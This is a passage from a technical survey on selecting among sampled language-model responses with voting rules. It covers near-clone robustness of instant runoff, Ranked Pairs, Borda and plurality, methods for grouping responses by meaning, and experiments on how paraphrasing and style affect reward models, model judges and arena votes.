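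We can use the two numbers in each cell to calculate how often a developer would change the result by dropping one of two near-clones at random. For instant runoff in the deliberation data, neither removal is safe for 4 per cent of pairs, and exactly one is safe for another 11 per cent. A random removal therefore changes the result in about 10 per cent of cases (4 plus half of 11). The figure is about 11 per cent for Ranked Pairs and 18 per cent for both Borda and plurality. In the Scottish elections, it is 3 per cent for instant runoff and Ranked Pairs, 12 per cent for Borda and 14 to 15 per cent for plurality.

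The skating results do not help distinguish between the rules. There are only 48 near-clone pairs, and most competitions had a clear winner who would still win if another skater were removed.

Part of the advantage of instant runoff and Ranked Pairs is unrelated to clones. Delemazure also found that removing any one losing statement would leave the result unchanged in 90 per cent of the deliberation groups under instant runoff and 95 per cent under Ranked Pairs, against 78 per cent under Borda and 74 per cent under plurality. When he applied the strong axiom to all pairs, however far apart, the scores were 0.62 for instant runoff and Ranked Pairs, 0.54 for Borda and 0.48 for plurality. Instant runoff leads plurality by 14 points on all pairs and by 12 on near-clones, so its lead does not grow as the pairs get closer. Its lead over Borda grows from 8 points to 14.

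The scores for all pairs are low mainly because of how the strong axiom works. If we remove the winner, the axiom requires its partner in the pair to win instead, and only one of the remaining statements can do so. With four statements and a single winner, the winner belongs to three of the six pairs, and at least two of those three must fail under any rule. The highest possible score is therefore 0.67, and instant runoff and Ranked Pairs come close to it. With m candidates the maximum is

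1 − 2(m − 2)/(m(m − 1)),

which is 0.76 for seven candidates and 0.92 for 24. This explains why the same two rules score 0.76 and 0.78 on all pairs in Scotland and 0.92 in skating, where the ballots are much longer. Comparing these scores across datasets mostly compares the lengths of the ballots.

Near-clones can exceed this maximum because it is an average over all pairs. If two statements are neighbours in most rankings and one of them wins, the other is often the runner-up and takes its place. In the deliberation data, the strong axiom holds more often for all four rules when α is lower. This supports Delemazure's conclusion that clone-independent rules are usually robust to near-clones in practice.

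The weak axiom is much less informative. At least 90 per cent of pairs satisfy it in every dataset and under every rule, with one exception, even among pairs that nobody would call clones. When there is one winner, every pair contains at least one loser, and removing a loser seldom changes the result. In the deliberation data, instant runoff scores 0.96 both on near-clones and on all pairs. It fails less often for pairs that all five members separate (3 per cent) than for pairs that two of them separate (5 per cent). Pairs that everyone separates tend to combine a statement that nearly everyone likes with one that nearly everyone dislikes, and a developer can safely remove the disliked one.

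The exception is plurality with Scottish near-clones, at 0.87. Removing either candidate changes the result for 13 per cent of these pairs, while exactly one of the two removals changes it for only 3 per cent. Vote splitting between two candidates from one party would produce this pattern. Plurality is thus a poor way to choose among sampled responses when several give the same answer.

### Maximal lotteries and larger panels

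Delemazure did not test maximal lotteries, but the results for Ranked Pairs are a partial guide. Both rules always choose a Condorcet winner if there is one, and they still choose it after a losing statement is removed. They can differ when the majorities form a cycle, and the lottery's probabilities can also jump in those cases. Ranked Pairs fails the test of removing losers in 5 per cent of the deliberation groups, so at least that share has no Condorcet winner, because of either a cycle or a tie for first place. We don't know how much a maximal lottery's probabilities would change in those groups.

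Larger panels would make near-clones easier to interpret, because chance alone would rarely produce them. If five people rank four statements at random, the probability that a given pair has an α of at most 0.2 is 19 per cent. With 17 people, the probability is 0.6 per cent, and exact clones would appear on only about one ballot in 22,000.

One public dataset has panels of about that size. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four model responses to each of up to 20 prompts on contested subjects. OpenAI had already released the participants' input. After cleaning, 986 prompts remained, with about 17 people for each. To generate the responses, Hitzig and colleagues asked a model for different points of view on the ideal answer, had it write a response from each, and picked four at random. This method makes near-duplicates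 much less likely than ordinary repeated sampling does, so the data can show how often people rank different answers together but probably not how they treat paraphrases.

In a follow-up study, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people to rank three versions of a response for some of 140 prompts. One was the response that the earlier participants had ranked highest. A model produced the other two by rewriting it, once to meet criteria that participants had written and once for general helpfulness and clarity. These three texts are much more alike than the original four, but the ballot had no different answer that people could rank between them. The rankings can therefore show which wording people prefer, but not whether they would keep two similar wordings together if they had such an answer.

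## Grouping responses by meaning, checked against human labels

Rankings show which responses people keep together, but not whether those responses mean the same thing. Checking that requires a way to group texts by meaning. Researchers have developed several, mostly to detect when a model is unsure of an answer or to measure how varied its answers are. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) describe the main ones as versions of one relation, which takes two texts and returns a label or score for how close their meanings are. In their example, "10 cents" and "$0.10" look different but give the same answer. The methods differ in what they count as the same meaning, and dividing a list of responses into groups takes a further step after comparing pairs.

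### Entailment in both directions

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, treat two responses as equivalent if each entails the other, a test known as *bidirectional entailment*. They applied it with a natural language inference model, a neural network that labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The grouping works as follows:

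1. The first response starts a group.
2. The program compares the next response with a representative of the first group, such as its earliest member.
3. If the model returns "entailment" in both directions, the response joins that group.
4. If not, the program tries the next group, and it opens a new group when none matches.

With ten responses, this takes between 9 and 45 comparisons, depending on how many groups form. Each comparison needs up to two calls to the model, one for each direction.

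Kuhn and colleagues grouped responses by meaning to calculate *semantic entropy*, which is zero when all the responses fall into one group and rises as they spread over more groups. When it is high, the model may be inventing its answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the method further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. According to *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025), this later version gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked whether the first answer entailed the second.

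Including the question can matter because a fragment such as "Paris" is not a claim without it. The question can also be placed in front of both answers in the input to an inference model, but McCabe and colleagues left it out in their main experiments.

### Embeddings, judges and trained classifiers

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, a · b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The simplest method counts two responses as equivalent if their cosine exceeds a threshold. *Density clustering* instead groups responses that lie in crowded regions. The algorithm DBSCAN takes a radius, finds responses with enough neighbours within it, and joins them to their neighbours, their neighbours' neighbours and so on. It leaves isolated responses ungrouped. A variant, HDBSCAN, does not need a single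 fixed radius.

A model judge is a language model that reads the responses and either compares them two at a time or labels each one separately. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses the first method, prompting a judge to decide whether the second response would give a reader substantially new or different information. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used the second in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They had Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, assign each response to one core idea, and responses with the same label form a group.

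Researchers can also train a classifier on human judgements of equivalence. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two responses as *functionally equivalent* unless a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names are equivalent by this standard, although neither entails the other. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs themselves and used 1,000 of them to train DeBERTa, a small language model, to make the same judgement. Their program then compares each new response with a randomly chosen member of each existing group and adds it to the first group that matches.

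### Where the methods disagree

Two answers fail a strict two-way entailment test if one contains an extra fact. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers to "What is the capital of France?" One is just "Paris", and the other adds that the city is romantic and more than 2,000 years old. The long answer entails the short one, but the short one doesn't entail the city's age, so the test puts them in different groups.

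Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, tested three pairs of this kind with an inference model and an embedding model.

| Question | How the two answers differ | Two-way entailment | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do mitochondria do? | One adds "in the body" | No | 0.974 |
| What happens when you heat ice? | They describe melting and boiling in a different order | No | 0.893 |
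| What do mammals have in common? | One adds humans and dogs as examples | No | 0.927 |

The answers about mitochondria and mammals fail because one answer in each pair is more specific than the other. The answers about ice also fail, but the inference model seems to have made a mistake there, since both describe ice melting and the water then boiling.

Grewal and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity handles such variation better. But embeddings can make the opposite error of treating different meanings as similar. "You can safely reheat this risotto" and "You cannot safely reheat this risotto" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their vectors may be close even though the advice is contradictory. An inference model should label the pair a contradiction.

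Responses to the same prompt are similar in many ways even when they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of model responses with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median cosine of about 0.70 when Claude Fable 5 identified the ideas, and about 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Responses to unrelated prompts typically had a cosine of 0.11. With a threshold of 0.8, a developer would wrongly merge 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs with different ideas. These figures apply to one embedding model, text-embedding-3-small. Grewal and colleagues used a different one, so a threshold chosen from their examples might not suit text-embedding-3-small.

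A judge that tests whether the second response adds information can give a different verdict when the order is reversed. The long answer about Paris adds something to the short one, but not the reverse. A developer can ask in both orders, but must then decide what to do when the verdicts differ.

### Why the groups can depend on the order

Dividing responses into groups without ambiguity requires an *equivalence relation*. Every response must match itself, matches must work in both directions, and the relation must be *transitive*, meaning that if x matches y and y matches z, then x matches z. True mutual entailment meets all three conditions, but entailment as measured by a model may not be transitive, because the model can classify the first two pairs as matches but not the third. This is especially likely with vague statements. For the cooking time of a risotto, "forty minutes" might match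 "about three quarters of an hour", which might match "just under an hour", but the first and last are harder to equate.

Similarity above a cosine threshold is not transitive, even when the vectors are perfectly accurate. If x and z each have a cosine of 0.8 with y, the cosine between x and z can be as low as 2 × 0.8² − 1 = 0.28. If they each have a cosine of 0.95 with y, it can be as low as 0.805.

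Relaxing the entailment test also breaks transitivity. To solve the Paris problem, Kaur and colleagues score a pair by the stronger of its two directions, so entailment one way is enough. Now consider three responses:

- A: Cook a mushroom risotto with white wine.
- B: Cook a mushroom risotto.
- C: Cook a mushroom risotto without any alcohol.

Responses A and C both entail B, so B matches both, but A and C contradict each other. The number of groups then depends on the rule for adding a response to a group and on when B is processed.

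| A response joins a group if | B first | B second | B last |
|---|---|---|---|
| it matches the group's first member | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| it matches a randomly chosen member | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| it matches every member | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| any chain of matches connects it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rules always give the same number of groups, but each has a drawback. If a response must match every member of a group, B joins A or C, depending on which of them arrived first. If a chain of matches is enough, A and C end up in the same group even though they contradict each other. DBSCAN groups responses through chains, so a wide radius can put quite different responses together.

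Kaur and colleagues found irrelevant responses in some groups and suspect that relying on a single member is the cause. Their own method averages a new response's scores against all members of a group. The response joins the group with the highest average if that average exceeds 0.5/(0.5 + k), where k is the number of groups so far. In the risotto example, suppose matching pairs score 0.9 and the contradictory pair scores 0.1. If B arrives first or second, the last response averages 0.5 against the existing group, above the cut-off of 1/3, so all three end up together. If B arrives last, A and C have already formed separate groups.

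The cut-off also falls as the number of groups grows, from 0.33 with one group to 0.09 with five. A late response can therefore join a group that it would have been too different to join earlier.

If a developer puts one entry per group on the ballot, the same three texts could produce one risotto candidate or two, depending on their order. Shuffling the responses and regrouping them would show which pairs stay together regardless of order.

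### Agreement with human labels on short answers

McCabe and colleagues compared several methods with groups made by a human annotator. Their dataset contains 131 questions that have more than one correct answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and the annotator sorted the answers by meaning. The comparison uses three measures:

- *Pairwise agreement* is the share of all pairs that the method and the annotator treat the same way, either together or apart.
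- The *Fowlkes–Mallows index* considers only pairs that at least one of them puts together. It is √(PR), where P is the share of the method's pairs that the annotator also puts together, and R is the share of the annotator's pairs that the method also puts together.
- *Normalised mutual information* measures how much a response's group in one grouping reveals about its group in the other. It is 0 if the groupings are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

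The table gives the averages for questions whose answers the annotator divided into at least two groups.

| Method | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Two-way entailment, inference model without the question | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
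| DBSCAN, radius 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

A different method does best on each measure, and the best methods score similarly. Entailment has the practical advantage of not needing a radius. DBSCAN does about as well with a radius of 0.05 but much worse with 0.15, and a developer without human labels would not know which to use.

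A high Fowlkes–Mallows index can be misleading when most answers to a question mean the same thing. If two thirds of the response pairs belong together, a method that puts every response into one group has a pairwise agreement of 0.67 and a Fowlkes–Mallows index of 0.82, but its mutual information is zero. DBSCAN with a radius of 0.15 comes fairly close to this pattern, probably because it merges most of the answers.

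Even at the best pairwise agreement, 0.85, the method and the annotator disagree on about seven of the 45 pairs in a sample of ten responses. They disagree this often even on questions that can be answered in a few words, where responses seldom include extra facts or differ in emphasis.

McCabe and colleagues also report results for questions where the annotator put all the answers in one group, but those results are hard to interpret. Every merger is correct on such questions, so a wider radius should increase agreement. Yet the reported agreement for DBSCAN falls from 0.80 to 0.76 when the radius increases from 0.10 to 0.15.

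Much of the other evidence for these methods is indirect, because researchers usually test whether the resulting uncertainty score predicts wrong answers. Grewal and colleagues replace groups with a score, one minus the average cosine similarity across all pairs of responses. On one set of questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, this score accepted 78 per cent of the correct answers and 26 per cent of the wrong ones, while semantic entropy accepted 65 and 17 per cent. They argue that entailment too readily separates equivalent answers, and the results are consistent with this. But a score can predict errors well without identifying which responses belong together, which is what finding duplicates on a ballot requires.

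### Longer and open-ended responses

Zhang and colleagues tested their classifier on material closer to ordinary use, including requests for stories, opinions and advice from real conversations with ChatGPT. It agreed with their own labels on 79 per cent of 100 pairs kept out of training. An appendix gives 71 per cent instead, but both passages report an *F1 score* (which combines precision and recall for equivalent pairs) of 0.811. On 100 pairs, that score is possible with 21 errors but not with 29, so 79 per cent is probably correct. With so few pairs, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere between 71 and 87 per cent.

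The same calculation implies that between 45 and 66 of the 100 pairs were equivalent, so calling every pair equivalent would have been right at most 66 times. The classifier did clearly better than that, and it also outperformed measures of word overlap and the OpenAI models that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same labels.

Accuracy may be higher for narrower tasks. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that a classifier for solutions to mathematical problems was right on 89 per cent of 200 held-out examples. Mathematical solutions have a clearer structure than dinner suggestions, so the result may not carry over to other prompts.

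For creative writing, the methods can disagree even about the rough number of groups. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that language models repeat themselves and one another. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the paper's main example was a two-dimensional plot of embeddings in which 25 models' responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" formed just two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues made similar plots of newer models' responses and found that two dimensions captured only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation.

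They also analysed 2,150 responses to this prompt that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models. One clustering method found 42 or 44 groups, depending on how many embedding dimensions it used. HDBSCAN found five and left about a tenth of the responses ungrouped, while a third method suggested four. A language model recorded what each response compared time to and listed 144 different things, or 78 after excluding one model that answered with long brainstorming lists. Yet 90.2 per cent of the responses mentioned a river, and only 3.3 per cent mentioned weaving. The number of groups is therefore a poor measure of how concentrated the responses are, because most groups can be tiny.

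Some responses do not belong to exactly one group. In a newer set of 750 responses giving metaphors about time, 132 offered several metaphors to choose from. A response that compares time to both a river and a thief overlaps with two groups, but all the grouping procedures above assign it to at most one. Other responses have no clear central idea. Across twelve topics, the judge could not classify 20 per cent of the responses to a plain request for a metaphor, and 39 to 45 per cent of the responses to the prompts that most strongly encouraged originality.

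Grouping by meaning also requires choosing a level of detail. Two responses can both call time a river, with one saying that it carries us away and the other that it wears down stone. A judge will group them together if it records only the image, but not if it considers the point of the comparison.

### How often sampled responses fall into one group

Zhang and colleagues gave 1,100 prompts to each of 20 models that were current in 2024 and early 2025. They sampled ten responses per prompt at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unmodified. Their classifier found an average of 2.88 distinct answers among ten responses from GPT-4o and 1.76 among ten from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Smaller models repeated themselves less. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 averaged 5.66 distinct answers, while the 27-billion-parameter version averaged 3.03.

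Zhang and colleagues print five GPT-4o responses to a prompt asking for the best car to get in 2023. All five recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, in slightly different words. Eight people at the researchers' institution answered the same prompt and named eight different cars.

The classifier's errors distort these averages. Suppose ten responses all mean the same, but the classifier wrongly separates 10 per cent of equivalent pairs, independently each time. The procedure then finds about 1.6 groups on average instead of one, so an average of 1.76 could come from a model that nearly always gives the same answer. If all ten responses differ in meaning and the classifier wrongly matches 10 per cent of pairs, the procedure finds about seven groups instead of ten. Errors of this size are too small to explain the difference between 1.76 and 5.66, but smaller differences between models are less reliable.

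Newer models also repeat themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 50 metaphors on each of twelve topics from each of 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 750 responses about time, 80.5 per cent used the river, as did 85.1 per cent of those that committed to one metaphor. Time was one of the least varied topics. On average over the twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48 per cent of the responses that the judge could classify. A ballot of four responses drawn at random from a pool with that share has a 66 per cent chance of containing at least two that express the most common idea, although they may develop it differently.

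The average cosine between two responses from the same model to the same prompt was 0.805, which agrees with what Jiang and colleagues found for earlier models. But two responses with different ideas typically have a cosine of about 0.7, so the average is weak evidence of repetition. Jiang and colleagues also reported that 61.2 per cent of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some of the similarity seems to come from repeated content.

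Developers can reduce the repetition by changing how they ask. Zhang and colleagues found that a general instruction to be original helped only slightly. Asking for another answer while the model could see its previous ones helped much more, bringing three leading models close to the variety of the human answers. But these responses are not independent samples, so their frequencies do not show how likely the model is to give each answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the most effective rewordings lowered the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

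A small sample can also miss meanings. McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA* that methods based on repeated sampling typically use only about ten responses, so the usual entropy calculation underestimates variety. A classical correction, the *Good–Turing* estimate, uses the number of groups with only one member. Suppose ten responses fall into four groups with 6, 2, 1 and 1 members. Two of the ten responses are alone in their group, so the estimated probability that the next response has a new meaning is 2/10. The estimated total number of meanings is 4/(1 − 0.2) = 5.

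This correction assumes that the grouping is right. If a method wrongly separates a paraphrase from its group, the paraphrase becomes another group of one. In the example, separating one of the six raises the number of groups to five and the number of single-member groups to three. The estimated total then rises from 5 to 5/(1 − 0.3), or about 7, although the responses are unchanged.

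## Rewording experiments: whether responses with the same meaning are ranked alike

A developer can safely put just one response per meaning on the ballot only if annotators would have ranked the merged responses together. The definitions don't guarantee this, so experiments are needed to measure how often it happens.

### Two small ballots

Suppose the dinner prompt produces a risotto recipe, a chicken recipe, a refusal to discuss food and an essay on the history of rice. The third annotator is a vegetarian.

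| Annotator | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | risotto | chicken | refusal | essay |
| 2 | chicken | risotto | essay | refusal |
| 3 | risotto | essay | refusal | chicken |

The refusal and the essay are exact clones because no one ranks a recipe between them, but their only similarity is that neither helps the user make dinner.

Now suppose the ballot contains a terse risotto recipe, a wordy version of the same recipe, and the chicken.

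| Annotators | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | wordy risotto | chicken | terse risotto |
| 2 | terse risotto | chicken | wordy risotto |
| 3 | wordy risotto | terse risotto | chicken |
| 2 | chicken | wordy risotto | terse risotto |

Half of the annotators put the chicken between the two risotto recipes, so α is 0.5, which is worse than the average of 1/3 for a ballot of three. Only two annotators put the longer risotto recipe between the terse one and the chicken, so by this measure the terse recipe is closer to the chicken than to the longer risotto recipe.

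The wordy risotto beats the chicken by six votes to four and the terse one ties with it, so their margins are 0.2 and 0, a gap of only 0.2. The gap is small because the three annotators who want detail and the two who want brevity mostly cancel each other out. Since a margin is twice the win rate, minus one, the gap against a common opponent is twice the difference in win rates. If one wording wins 52 per cent of its comparisons with the chicken and another wins 47 per cent, the gap is 0.10. Many rewording experiments report win rates, and this conversion lets readers compare their results with the bounds for maximal lotteries.

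### Paraphrases and reward models

A reward model scores every response, so it ranks the responses on a ballot as a single annotator would. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewording changes these rankings. They started from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has a better and a worse response. They altered the texts in 28 ways that should leave the order unchanged, and checked how often ten leading reward models still scored the better response higher.

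Some alterations were mechanical, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others were paraphrases by a language model, which in one example turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Shark and dolphin". In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the better solution always gives its final answer in a box and the worse one always gives it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped these formats without changing the mathematics, accuracy fell in one case from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent.

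They also trained their own reward models and reported the effect of paraphrasing separately. The table gives accuracy on the original texts in per cent and the percentage points lost after paraphrasing. "Regularised" refers to a remedy explained below.

| Prompts | Standard, original | Standard, lost | Regularised, original | Regularised, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 5.0 | 90.5 | 1.4 |
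| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 6.6 | 66.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 11.8 | 78.9 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 5.5 |

These losses show that some paraphrases are not clones of their originals, although they can't be converted into margin gaps, because both responses changed and there was no fixed opponent. If a reward model ranked four texts (the better response, the worse response and a paraphrase of each) and put each paraphrase next to its original, the two pairs would form separate blocks, and the paraphrases would be in the same order as the originals. Every reversal therefore means that at least one paraphrase is separated from its original. A loss of five points requires reversals on at least 5 per cent of prompts, and probably more, since some reversals correct a mistake and offset others. The rate of separation could be higher still, because a reward model that ranks the better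 response first, the worse one second and their paraphrases third and fourth, in the same order, separates both pairs without a reversal.

Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. Wu and colleagues paraphrased the prompts as well as the responses, so the reworded prompts may have caused some of the reversals. They also checked only a few of the machine-written paraphrases by hand, so some of the others may have changed the meaning.

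Their remedy adds a penalty during training. If s is the human rating of a response y, and ỹ is a paraphrase of y, the reward model r minimises

(r(y) − s)² + λ(r(y) − r(ỹ))²,

with λ = 10 in the main experiments. The second term pushes the two scores together, which builds in the assumption of Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that similar texts receive similar rewards. In their abstract, Wu and colleagues say that this roughly halves the loss on difficult chat prompts. That is true of all the alterations together, where the loss falls from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but the loss from paraphrasing hardly changes.

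The penalty also lowers accuracy on the original texts. If we subtract the accuracy lost to paraphrasing from the original accuracy, the regularised model is right about paraphrased responses slightly more often than the standard one for ordinary chat (89.1 against 88.6 per cent) and safety (75.0 against 72.8). Although it is more consistent, it is right less often for difficult chat (60.0 against 64.0) and reasoning (79.4 against 81.7).

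Wu and colleagues then used both reward models to pick the best of 64 sampled responses, and the regularised model's picks won up to 59 per cent of comparisons. However, the judge was Llama 3 70B, which also generated the paraphrases for training and testing.

### Length and formatting in reward models

Changes in length and layout have much larger effects. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to write a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt, or another model where the incorrect response had to be harmful. They produced each response in three styles, which were concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. They then compared every version of the correct response with every version of the incorrect one, making nine comparisons per prompt. They call a comparison easy if the correct response has the more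 elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average of the nearly 40 models tested, but its accuracy on hard comparisons was below chance. SOLAR instead scored plainer responses higher, so the tendency to score elaborate answers higher is common among reward models but not universal.

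We can derive a margin gap from these figures. Let A(s, t) be the accuracy when the correct response has style s and the incorrect one has style t, with 1 for concise and 2 for detailed. Then

A(2, 1) − A(1, 2) = [A(2, 1) − A(1, 1)] + [A(1, 1) − A(1, 2)].

In each bracket, one response changes style while its opponent stays the same. The same step works for the other two pairs of styles, so the difference between easy and hard accuracy is the sum of two shifts in win rate. The average shift is half that difference. A margin gap is twice a shift in win rate, so the average margin gap equals the whole difference, which is 0.42 for Skywork, 0.25 for Nemotron, and 0.12 in the opposite direction for SOLAR. These figures are averages over prompts. On any single prompt, barring ties, a reward model's margin against a given opponent is 1 or −1, so a change of style either leaves it the same or changes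 it by 2.

Part of this gap reflects differences in content, because the concise versions are summaries. In the chat prompts, correct responses average 40 tokens (words or parts of words) in the concise version and 351 in the detailed one, so the detailed version must contain material that the concise one lacks. Removing the formatting sometimes removed other text too. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to strip out the Markdown without altering the content, but correct responses to safety prompts shrank from 385 to 172 tokens on average.

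One of their examples reproduces the second ballot above with real scores. A reward model scored three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. A short answer that correctly mentions quantum superposition received 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer received 4.66. The correct answer therefore ranks between two versions of the same mistake, only 0.01 above the one that differs from it by a single word.

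Scoring correctness separately from verbosity doesn't reliably solve the problem. Nemotron's reward model does this, but Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores clearly distinguished right from wrong responses only for safety prompts. For mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong responses overlapped heavily. All of these results are for reward models from 2024. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models trained at large scale, also finds that length matters more than Markdown, but suggests that training at scale gradually overcomes the bias towards length.

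### Different answers that are equally good

Reward models also have to handle the reverse case, in which responses differ in meaning but deserve the same rank. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". On this part of the benchmark, called Ties, a reward model earns credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and for keeping the score gap between correct and incorrect answers larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct ones.

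Under the first condition, no wrong answer may rank between two correct ones, so the correct answers form a clone set in the reward model's ranking. Yet "red" and "green" don't mean the same thing, so grouping by meaning would separate them. The second condition limits how much the reward model may favour one correct answer over another. If red scores 3, indigo scores 1 and brown, a wrong answer, scores 0.5, the order is right, but the gap between red and indigo is four times the gap between indigo and brown. Malik and colleagues point out that training a language model on such scores would teach it to give less varied answers.

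The leading models on the benchmark had combined scores between 67.2 and 90.6 out of 100. Training data made a large difference in some cases. Malik and colleagues trained Qwen 7B Instruct on two preference datasets separately, which gave scores of 62.4 and 56.0, and then on both together, which gave 87.6. For Tulu 8B SFT, combining the datasets only raised the score from 56.1 and 57.5 to 60.6.

### Model judges and their instructions

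A model judge is given instructions as well as responses, and either can be reworded. Two recent benchmarks reword the instructions. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how often a judge reaches the same decision under two phrasings of one question. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) runs a similar test on 12 datasets and six families of judges, and proposes combining verdicts from several phrasings. Combining them only selectively achieved 86 per cent of the robustness gain from doing so every time, at about twice the cost of a single verdict instead of five times.

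These tests show how stable the annotator is, but not whether it ranks paraphrased responses alike, because the responses never change. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes a relevant test, in which a model paraphrases or reformats a response and the judge should keep its score the same. The suite also rewrites responses to make them wrong, which should change the judge's verdict. Both checks are necessary because a judge that gave every response the same score would pass the first.

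Two responses could pass the paraphrase test perfectly and still not be clones. A judge that scores on a five-point scale might give a 4 to both risotto answers and to the chicken answer, and under Tideman's definition, clones cannot tie with a response outside their set.

*JudgeSense* also notes that judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical prompts. Suppose a judge reverses 6 per cent of its verdicts when it repeats the same comparison, and 10 per cent after a paraphrase. Only about four percentage points are then due to the wording. A developer who counted every reversal as evidence against clones would have to conclude that even two copies of the same string are not clones.

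### Votes by people

Reward models learn from human preferences, but their mistakes may come from the training rather than from the people, so none of these results can stand in for human evidence. The largest body of human evidence comes from arenas, websites where a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The best known is Chatbot Arena. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), its operators estimated how votes depend on length and formatting. They added a term for style to the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives

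P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), β measures the strength of each language model, and z describes how the two answers differ in style. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total, rescaled to standard deviations. The fitted γ was 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for lists, headers and bold type.

Two newer studies use similar methods. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents train ten language models and asked people to compare the results in two rounds, with further training in between. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government.

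To turn these estimates into margin gaps, suppose an answer faces an equally strong opponent in the same style, so it wins half the time. If we increase a feature with a coefficient of 0.249 by one standard deviation, the win rate rises to 56.2 per cent, a gap of 0.12. The table applies this calculation to all four sets of estimates.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round | Compar:IA |
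|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Lists | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Headers | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Bold type | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Longer answers do better in every column, but the columns have little else in common. Some of the variation is due to chance. The estimates from the first round of RSI Arena use only 795 votes, and the 95 per cent interval for length corresponds to a gap between −0.02 and 0.18. The scales also differ, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardise the raw difference between two answers rather than the difference relative to their total. The features are also hard to separate. In the French data, bold type raises the odds of winning by 27 per cent when it is the only style feature in the model, by 19 per cent alongside four other kinds of formatting, and by 11 per cent once length and language are included.

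Raw figures can greatly exaggerate the effect of style. In the first round of RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72 per cent of the decisive votes, but this figure also reflects every other advantage that longer answers had. The adjusted figures could still be too high or too low because, as LMSYS acknowledges, the analysis is observational, and a reasoned explanation makes an answer both longer and better. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to address this.

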